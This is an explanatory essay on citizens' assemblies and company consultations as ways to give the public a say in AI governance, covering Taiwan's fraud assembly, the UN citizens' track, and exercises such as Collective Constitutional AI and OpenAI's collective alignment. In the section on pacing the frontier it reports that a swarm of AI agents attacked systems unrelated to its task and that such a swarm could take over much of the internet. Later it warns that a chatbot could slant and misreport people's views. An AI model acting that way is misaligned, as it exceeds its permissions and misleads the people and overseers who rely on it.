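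Members then spend several days hearing evidence, usually from experts who disagree. They discuss it at small tables, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from dominating. They draft recommendations, vote on them, and send a report to whoever convened them.

Assemblies often require more than a bare majority, partly because even a perfectly random group of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. A 55% vote is therefore very weak evidence of what most people would decide after the same discussion, while an 80% vote is fairly good evidence.

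### Four cases

| | Convener | Members | Question | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2019 | The data protection regulator and health researchers | 36, in two juries | When should an AI system give up some accuracy so that it can explain its decisions? | Put accuracy first in health care; give explanations at least equal weight in hiring and criminal justice |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | Connected by Data, a campaign group | 11 | What should follow from the debates around the government's AI Safety Summit? | A global AI body that includes citizens; training for workers; more public panels |
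| Taiwan, 2024 | Ministry of Digital Affairs | 447 | How should the country protect people from AI-generated fraud and false information online? | Make platforms verify advertisers and answer for fraudulent adverts |
| Belgium, 2024 | The Belgian government, during its presidency of the EU Council | 60 | How should the EU develop and use AI? | Nine messages, asking for trustworthy AI under human oversight |

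Taiwan's assembly has the clearest link to a law. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 people met online in groups of about ten on one day in March 2024. Large majorities wanted platforms to check who was paying for adverts. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires this and can make platforms liable for victims' losses.

The assembly probably deserves only part of the credit. Fake adverts that used celebrities' faces were already a national scandal, and Taiwan had passed narrower rules on investment adverts in 2023. But the assembly allowed the ministry to show the platforms that ordinary people had considered the objections to liability and still wanted it. The ministry that asked the question was also responsible for online advertising, so it could act on the answer.

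In 2019, British citizens' juries considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding whether an offender should go to court or into a rehabilitation programme. They reasoned that a stroke patient mostly needs the right diagnosis, but a rejected applicant needs to know what to change or challenge. In 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance advising organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The guidance isn't a statutory code, so companies can depart from it.

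By contrast, a campaign group convened the 2023 panel, so no government department had to respond to it. The panel's members followed public events held alongside the summit at Bletchley Park and then gave their verdict.

Belgium's panel had an official convener, but it first met in February 2024, two months after negotiators had settled the text of the EU's AI Act. That was too late to influence the main law on its subject, though the panel's messages could still inform later policy.

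Of the four, only Belgium's assembly came close to asking what AI should be for. Its members could discuss where Europe should want AI as well as how to restrain it, while the others dealt with rules. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, published the report of a 2025 Swiss assembly with a wider remit. The 40 participants chose five issues themselves, set two objectives for each, and made 20 proposals. They addressed some proposals to politicians and others to society at large, where nobody in particular has to act on them.

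None of these groups had a budget to divide between, for example, health research and tutoring. The two that got results answered narrow questions from bodies that already had the power to act. Four or five cases can't prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A regulator that asks about explanations can write guidance the following year, while a government that asks what AI is for would need several ministries to agree on changes to research spending, school policy and purchasing.

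Official backing doesn't guarantee a result either. Canada held a series of citizens' assemblies on online platforms. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, summarises their recommendations, which included a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency about algorithmic decisions. A 2024 government bill would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

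### A citizens' track at the UN

In 2026, campaigners tried to give assemblies a regular place in international talks. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Campaigners had prepared for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance for months. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) asked for decentralised assemblies whose conclusions would feed into the next Dialogue in 2027. A white paper followed on the opening day. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, also by Davies, explains that community assemblies around the world would discuss AI, and international forums would create "docking points", places on the official agenda for leaders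 to hear the results. Leaders would have to respond to the results but could still reject them.

The campaign also published a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI over five years. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) counts over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 per process, far more than an assembly can seat, so the total must include much looser consultations. It still suggests that people have had plenty of chances to discuss AI, but fewer of these processes required an official to reply.

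The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. CADE picks out themes including human rights, protecting children and "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means involving companies, universities and campaign groups. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. The first two were AI's promise for sustainable development and the gap between countries in computing power, data and skills. So governments did discuss what AI is for, but in very general terms.

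The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Center argues that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. That difficulty would also limit the citizens' track attached to the Dialogue, as would the Dialogue's inability to make binding rules.

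Organisers have gone back to local work. In September the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, advertised online workshops, and others in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Geneva will host the next big AI summit in 2027. The campaigners may get a better hearing there than in New York, because Switzerland's foreign ministry helped pay for the campaign's early work.

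### The companies call for a slower pace

The most ambitious plan for an assembly came out of an argument about how fast AI should advance. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

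Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. He added that slowing down would also give society time for "the necessary public deliberations", though none of the three steps includes any.

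Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can worsen the risks, but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has a lot to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, even if its chief executive is sincere.

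### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when it held its assembly, think the public should set the pace of frontier AI. In 2023, they and Andrew Sorota argued for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

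Their reasoning starts from the race between companies, which takes place within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if America slowed down. If the race between the countries ended, they would lose that excuse.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and they settle for hares only when they stop trusting each other. Many people instead treat these races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

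In a stag hunt, players will cooperate without being forced if they are assured that the others will too. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators could provide the verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. A rival company therefore has reason to doubt the evaluators, and a rival government has more. The assembly is supposed to be the witness.

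Some invented numbers show how much trust this requires. Suppose a country gets 10 if everyone slows down, 7 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while a rival races. If p is the probability that all its rivals will slow down, it should slow down too when

10p + 0 × (1 − p) > 7

so p has to be above 70%. Trust also has to cover everybody at once. A company that is 90% sure of each of four rivals, independently, can be only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% sure of all four, so it should race. A witness who raised its confidence in each rival to 92% would bring the total to about 72%, and the company should then slow down. Fairly small gains in trust can therefore matter a great deal, which is the best thing about the proposal.

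### Could an assembly reassure Washington and Beijing?

But the figure of 7 for racing assumes that a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, and some governments may disagree. Suppose a government values a lead at 15 if nothing goes wrong and at 0 if it ends in disaster, and puts the chance of disaster at d. Racing while its rival slows down is then worth 15 × (1 − d), which is more than 10 whenever d is below one-third. A government that put the risk at 10% would be in a prisoner's dilemma that no witness could resolve, because it would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

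So the argument depends on how dangerous the leaders in Washington and Beijing think the race is. An assembly might change their view a little, but evidence from incidents and tests would probably change it more.

Even where the game is a stag hunt, the assembly has to give each side new information. Sixty or a hundred people chosen by lottery can't inspect a data centre or judge whether a company has hidden a training run, so they would have to rely on the evaluators. If Beijing distrusts an American evaluator, it gains little from hearing an assembly repeat the evaluator's findings. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post of August 2026, similarly argues that assemblies are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident.

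Arms control offers a more direct method. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, so neither had to trust a third party. AI is harder to inspect than missiles, since a model is a file and a training run looks much like any other heavy computing, but that is a reason to improve inspection.

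Membership would also be contentious. A hundred seats allocated by population would give China about 17 and the United States about four. American officials could easily dismiss the result for that reason, and would also ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government. A global assembly is still possible. Organisers convened 100 people by lottery for the UN climate conference in 2021, and *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor that would also begin with climate. But governments can listen politely to a climate assembly without giving up anything they regard as a military advantage.

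An assembly could do other parts of the job better. It could decide which risks justify a slowdown, so that companies no longer set the thresholds they are judged by. The forum post suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks depend on judging what people should accept, which lay members are well placed to do. A well-known verdict would also make it more embarrassing for an elected government to break its word. That pressure would be much weaker in China, and each side needs assurance from the other.

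Governments have since taken some steps without an assembly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, that a White House accord recommends similar arrangements across the industry, and that the United States and China have moved towards a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show either side how fast the other is developing AI. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, which are unlikely to reassure Beijing.

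### Farrell and Han's objection

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a more basic criticism that applies even to a perfectly run assembly. They argue that people who work on AI have fixed on random selection and polite discussion because these offer a version of democracy with the politics taken out. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell traces the problem to a distinction in Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*.

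Pitkin was writing about proportional representation, whose supporters wanted a parliament to be an exact likeness of the country. She quotes the Comte de Mirabeau, who told a French assembly in 1789 that a representative body should be to the nation what a map is to its land. She called this descriptive representation, in which a small group stands for a larger one because the two are alike.

Pitkin argued that a body that represents people only by resembling them can, like a map, provide information about what they are like or what they think. Acting for them is different. A lawyer acts with the client's authorisation, and the client can later demand an account and find another lawyer. Resemblance, in Pitkin's words, "entails neither authorization nor accountability". She thought this was why supporters of representation by resemblance so often wanted assemblies to talk rather than govern.

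Farrell argues that the public hasn't asked groups chosen by lottery to decide anything, and that these groups don't report back to it. They have usually broken up before anyone who dislikes their conclusions can complain. Whoever convened the group can then use the conclusions they like. Farrell thinks this suits two kinds of people in the AI industry. Sincere engineers enjoy the technical problem of building a better sample. More cynical managers can hand over awkward questions that earn them nothing, such as how a chatbot should describe a politician, and keep the decisions about releases and money. He stresses that many of the people involved are genuine idealists.

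Farrell and Han also argue that a lottery leaves out the unions, churches, parties and movements in which people mostly form political opinions over years. Groups that expect to meet again have a reason to compromise, and a group that loses today keeps taking part because it may win later. Sixty strangers who meet for three weekends have no shared history and don't expect to work together again.

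David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families set goals for the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. They argued for about ten years, longer than ChatGPT has existed, over how much age and medical need should count. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most of them could accept the result. They had a stake in the outcome, which organisers of citizens' assemblies often try to avoid when choosing members.

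### What defenders reply

Supporters of assemblies see some of these supposed faults as advantages. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation DemocracyNext, says in *Citizens Assemblies*, a podcast interview, that random selection removes many of the incentives that come with elections, including short-termism. Members who will never stand for office have no donors to please, which is a real benefit when AI companies spend heavily on lobbying. But Farrell complains that voters can't punish members who don't seek election.

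DemocracyNext adds that people should take turns making decisions about AI, because it affects everybody but nobody can take part in every decision. Lasting groups also leave many people out. Patients and doctors could organise around kidneys because they knew they were affected, but someone whose job application an AI system quietly rejected may never find others in the same position.

Defenders reply that a government can give an assembly the authorisation that selection by lottery does not. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set up a permanent citizens' council by law in 2019, and politicians there have to respond publicly to its assemblies' recommendations and explain any they reject. In Ireland, after a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government left the decision to voters in a 2018 referendum, and 66% voted in favour. In the August 2026 essay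 *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore also supports combining assemblies with referendums, and says that only public authorities can provide official standing and a commitment to act.

This is a good answer, but it accepts most of Pitkin's point. In Ireland the authority came from the vote, and in Belgium it came from an elected parliament that voters can remove. A group chosen by lottery to consider AI therefore seems most useful as an adviser to a body that answers to the public, which is roughly how Taiwan used one. The objection is stronger against a global assembly, because there is no world electorate to ratify its conclusions and no world parliament to answer for them.

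### Can AI run the discussion?

Citizens' assemblies are expensive and seat few people, so researchers have tried using language models to include more people. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question about British policy. One language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to pick a winner. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers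 repeated the exercise with 200 people balanced to resemble the British population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better than the machine. Members also never spoke to each other. They learned each other's views from the statement, and nobody had to defend a view to someone it would hurt.

Governments and politicians have since used AI outside the laboratory. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California, a state platform that uses AI to support a public discussion of how AI will affect work and society. In Japan, a party called Team Mirai lets people describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. If enough people support a draft, the party's legislators may take it to parliament. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*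 reports that the party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote. Farrell's objection hardly applies to Team Mirai, because voters chose its legislators and can vote them out. But the people who use a party's chatbot are volunteers, and they probably resemble the public much less than people chosen by a balanced lottery would.

Landemore would go much further and ask the world directly about AI's purpose, starting with "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" AI models would put this question to hundreds of millions of people through the large companies' chatbots and draft a short statement within months. Participants would then test the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. The result would be like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners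 cite although no court enforces it.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since it would rest on a large but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity. The models could also distort the draft. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. A model that summarises a hundred million answers could make them sound more like its own, and few participants would be able to tell.

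Somebody in government would have to catch such errors. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from May 2026 accepts that AI can extend deliberation far beyond the tens or hundreds of people in an ordinary assembly, but argues that public institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation on that scale. If a ministry received 100,000 comments on AI in schools and a model sorted them into twelve themes, its staff would need to know whether the model had merged the objections of disabled pupils' parents into a general theme about "access". They could check by reading a random sample of 1,000 comments, but if only 200 of the 100,000 came from those parents, the sample would include about two of their comments.

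## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

An AI company is better placed than most ministries to sort 100,000 comments and check the result, and it can act on the comments by retraining a model. Several of the largest developers have consulted the public since 2023, but they mostly set the terms themselves and always kept the final decision.

### The first experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants, in a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, to find ways for people to decide how AI should behave. Its sample questions included whether chatbots should give medical or legal advice, and how far they should adapt to each user's tastes. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries applied. One winning team collected judgements about particular cases, much as courts build case law. Another asked Americans what a chatbot should pay attention to in hard conversations,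 such as one with a girl considering an abortion, and then asked other participants which answers were wiser.

OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it reported that public opinion had often changed during the projects and that teams had struggled to recruit people with poor internet access. It set up a team to continue the work. The programme produced useful prototypes, but it is hard to identify a rule in ChatGPT that came from it.

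Anthropic went a step further and trained a model on what people told it. Its usual method, constitutional AI, relies on a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, turned opinions into training in four steps:

1. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, using Polis, an online tool that Taiwan had made well known.
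2. Polis grouped people who voted alike. It found two main groups, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both.
3. The researchers merged duplicates and rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. One told the model to choose the answer most accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.
4. A model compared pairs of answers using these instructions, and its choices supplied the reward signal for training a small version of Claude.

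The second step works like the rules that reward support from opposing groups. It removed questions the groups disagreed about, including some that most needed a decision, such as whether an AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic then compared models trained on the two constitutions. Both did equally well in language and maths, and human judges found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, with the largest differences for disability and physical appearance. On contentious topics, it was more likely to recast the question in positive terms than to refuse.

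An ordinary group of people can write principles that make a good chatbot. The models differed only slightly, perhaps because the wording of a constitution matters less than one would expect, or perhaps because standard tests miss most of what it changes.

Very little of this reached the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic used one of the clauses, about disability, to train a model it released. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a long document written mostly as explanation, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls a "detailed description of Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it does not appear to have repeated the public exercise. One participant's sentence would also be harder to trace through a long essay than through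 a list.

Meta's Community Forums gave people more of a chance to think. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on generative AI as a Deliberative Poll, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States held small-group discussions and put questions to experts. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. These answers are closer to considered preferences than votes on Polis, where nobody has to hear an argument. But Meta treated the answers as advice, so outsiders can't easily tell what it did with them.

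### OpenAI's 2025 study

By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, early results led to some changes in its model specification, though the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A larger effort followed that August, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in unusual detail.

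The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not read the Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also rated descriptions of what a good answer would do, and could write their own.

Researchers then gave the same answers to an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank them according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

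The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a ranker that guessed would score 50%. OpenAI points out that the ranker had also learned earlier from data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, that people would want a chatbot to respond to the indirect hints of suicide in one conversation, but a researcher couldn't read the responses of a million people.

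The proposals then went through internal review. Staff weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the study could not measure. They were less likely to accept a change the higher it stood in the Spec's order of authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary, gives these outcomes:

| What participants favoured | Decision | Result or reason |
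|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | New wording allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits particular people's characteristics to manipulate them |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

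The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule. So far, the company has not made changes that participants wanted but it considered risky.

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone who would like help writing to his uncle about an election might be horrified by a campaign that writes a different message to each of ten million voters. Participants looked at one conversation at a time, so OpenAI never asked them about such a campaign. A citizens' assembly could have heard this objection and answered it. OpenAI instead set participants' opinions aside, partly because they didn't take into account an objection the participants had not heard.

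The company is candid about this and other weaknesses. It names these limits:

- The sample was small and could read English, and the company picked the requests.
- No ranker can apply the Spec objectively, because the Spec leaves room for interpretation.
- Staff who know what the Spec is meant to require can't check hundreds of thousands of rankings.
- A process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy, since people find those parts hard to understand.
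- Nobody took the final proposals back to participants to ask whether they matched what people had meant.
- The study looked for shared preferences and left disagreements between participants for later.
- Some of the answers came from before a newer method of safety training.
- Participants judged behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

Of these problems, the failure to go back to the participants would have been the easiest to fix. A person who ranks one answer above another may have liked its tone, length or politics. Staff who infer a rule from that ranking are guessing at her reasons, even when she has written some of them down.

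### Reading the reasons behind a ranking

OpenAI published the reasons in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) cleaned the data from the August study and kept 986 requests with about 15,000 criteria for judging the answers. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this).

In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On balance, participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold. The researchers published a full version of the data, which keeps such conflicts, and a core version with up to four compatible criteria for each request. For the manager's request, the core version includes a warning about the law and a challenge to the stereotype, but not the neutral tone. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the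 core version often reflects participants' dominant views.

The full version can produce a score for any answer. Each criterion that the answer meets adds

average rating × n^¼

where n is the number of people who rated it, and the researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only slightly more. A criterion with an average rating of +4 from 16 people adds 4 × 2 = 8. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated +10 adds 10, although nobody else saw it. If the researchers had multiplied by n itself, the first would have added 64 and the second still 10. They describe their formula as one option among many and invite others to try better ones.

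To test the scores, they asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Most had taken part in the first study, but 297 were new. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores did better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, matching it on about 75% of pairs. No score could have predicted every individual's choice, because participants disagreed.

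CoVal is valuable mainly because outsiders can inspect it. A critic can see what participants asked for and test whether a new model does it. In most consultations, the public has to trust the organiser's summary.

### Did any of this shape the current Model Spec?

Some public input probably survives in the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, but the public does not seem to have had much direct influence on the rewrite. The new Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the Spec changed because models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Now that the text is finished, OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck, according to Constantin (2026) in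 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Under OpenAI's usual procedure, staff make the decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of proposals, along with problems that staff find, changes in safety policy, and new products. OpenAI credits many past changes to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". This claim seems plausible, since the August study changed the wording on political content.

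Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but he objected to some changes. OpenAI removed instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious" and classed this as retiring style guidance. He would have made both more prominent. OpenAI also began letting users override a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions. Ordinary people could have a view on either change without knowing how to train a model, and a panel of them could have discussed both in a weekend.

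### Six levels of democracy

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a way to grade these exercises. Its "Democracy Levels" measure how much power an organisation has handed over, in the way that engineers grade self-driving cars by how much the driver has handed over. The paper illustrates them with rules on AI persuasion, but they apply equally to a rule on when an AI tutor may give a pupil the full solution:

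| Level | Who decides | The tutor's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Staff write the rule |
| 1 | The company, after hearing the public | A public panel gives advice, and staff use it as they like |
| 2 | The public, unless the company vetoes | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the company rejects or amends it by a process fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The public | The rule takes effect if it is feasible and legal |
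| 4 | The public, at times the company can't choose | A new panel meets automatically, for example before each new tutor is released |
| 5 | The public, including how it decides | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

The paper puts Meta's forums at level 1 and Anthropic's exercise arguably there too. The same test gives these results for all four:

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who decided | Binding? | Level |
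|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs | Grant teams, with examples from OpenAI | OpenAI | No | 0, or 1 at most |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner, though participants could add statements | Anthropic | No | 1 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI | Meta, working with Stanford | Meta | No | 1 |
| Collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI | No | 1 |

In April 2026, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes. By this measure, OpenAI's best effort so far is one step above making the decisions alone.

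OpenAI could have reached level 2 without giving up much control. Participants would have had to approve the wording of each proposal, and the company would have had to publish its grounds for a veto before seeing the results. It could still have refused tailored political content, for instance under a published rule against enabling mass manipulation. People could then have checked whether the company was applying the rule or just avoiding an answer it disliked.

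A higher level is not always better. The paper warns against binding an organisation to a badly made decision, and it has separate tests for whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate. If the August study had been binding, OpenAI might have had to allow tailored political messages because of rankings by people who never considered a mass campaign.

Meta's Oversight Board shows why these tests are separate. Meta accepts the Board's rulings on individual posts, so the paper puts them at level 4, but Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. The Board's advice on wider policy is at level 1 because it is not binding. The rulings still show that a technology company can commit itself to decisions it doesn't control.

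### The questions companies kept for themselves

None of these exercises appears to have asked the public about release dates, pricing, advertising or profit. The requests in the August study came from twelve parts of the Spec, including fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Anthropic and Meta asked how a chatbot should behave. This is consistent so far with Farrell's suspicion that companies would keep decisions about releases and money for themselves.

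In March, OpenAI described a section of the Spec called "No other objectives", which commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time in the product that does users no good. Someone has to decide which time is "non-beneficial", since people may return daily because the product helps them or out of habit. This would be an excellent question for the public, but the study did not cover that part of the Spec.

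Companies have reasons to make some of these decisions themselves. Prices depend on costs and rivals' plans, which managers can't easily share with a thousand members of the public, and most people would reasonably want ChatGPT to be free. But the public could choose between realistic options. Before it announced its plan to test adverts, OpenAI could have given a representative panel its costs and asked whether free users should get adverts, a lower limit on use, or a slower model.

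*Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects third parties, when people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to make sharing it worthwhile. Its examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release, the incentives that leading developers work under, and major changes to models people have come to depend on. GPT-4o was one such model, and its users got it back in August 2025 by protesting. This favoured the people who felt most strongly and protested most loudly, though the families of people who had been harmed while using it had at least as much at stake.

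### Could a chatbot ask everyone?

Defenders of company consultations can reply that no government could reach as many people. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the population of any country except India and China. Landemore's August 2026 proposal that chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI depends on this reach. A chatbot could ask in almost any language, which would remove one of the August study's limits. It could also ask follow-up questions and reach people whose governments would never consult them. *Democratic AI is Possible* adds that developers can act faster than regulators and that their products cross borders.

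These are advantages, but getting many replies doesn't make a survey representative. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots and got more than two million back. It predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, who were richer than average, and Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

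Suppose 30% of a country's people use a chatbot, and 70% of these users want AI tutors in every school. Among everyone else, only 40% do. The share of the whole public is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%

If the people who reply are a random sample of the chatbot's users, the chatbot will report about 70% whether a thousand or ten million of them answer. More replies make the estimate of users' opinion more precise, but it will still be about 21 points away from the public's opinion. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole population would usually give a result within about three points of the public's opinion.

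Reaching many people also does not guarantee that they take part or that the company listens. From 2009 Facebook, now Meta, let users vote on changes to its rules. Any proposal that drew 7,000 comments automatically went to a vote, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part, which on paper was close to level 4. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a package that included abolishing the votes, and nearly nine in ten opposed it. But a binding result required about 300 million voters, so Facebook went ahead with the changes.

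### Users and the public

A consultation inside a product misses anyone who doesn't use the product. Some people are too young or too poor to use it, or live in countries where the company doesn't offer it. Others tried the chatbot and left because they disliked it, so the company doesn't hear from its harshest critics. Still others may never use it but are affected by it, such as a family living beside a data centre.

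The same person may also answer differently as a customer and as a citizen. In the experiments on AI for education, many parents would pay for an AI subscription for their own child but would prefer that no student could use AI. Such a parent might request better homework help if a chatbot asked her how to improve the product, but no chatbots at all if a school board asked what she wanted for all the children in the district. Both answers would be sincere, but a company is much more likely to ask how to improve its product.

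The company also controls the conversation in which people reply. Its chatbot, whose training rewards it for pleasing the person it is talking to, would word the question, choose the follow-ups and summarise the answers. If a user said she wanted less screen time for her children, the chatbot might tell her about the app's new parental controls and might summarise her answer as support for them.

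An independent organisation could reduce these problems by surveying a random sample of the whole population, including people who have never used the product, and comparing their answers with those of users. A company could still offer its chatbot to anyone who wanted to say more. But if users wanted fewer restrictions and the wider public wanted more, someone would have to decide whose answer counted, and a company that earns money from users has an interest in the result.

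## How can laws and elections hold developers to a public purpose?

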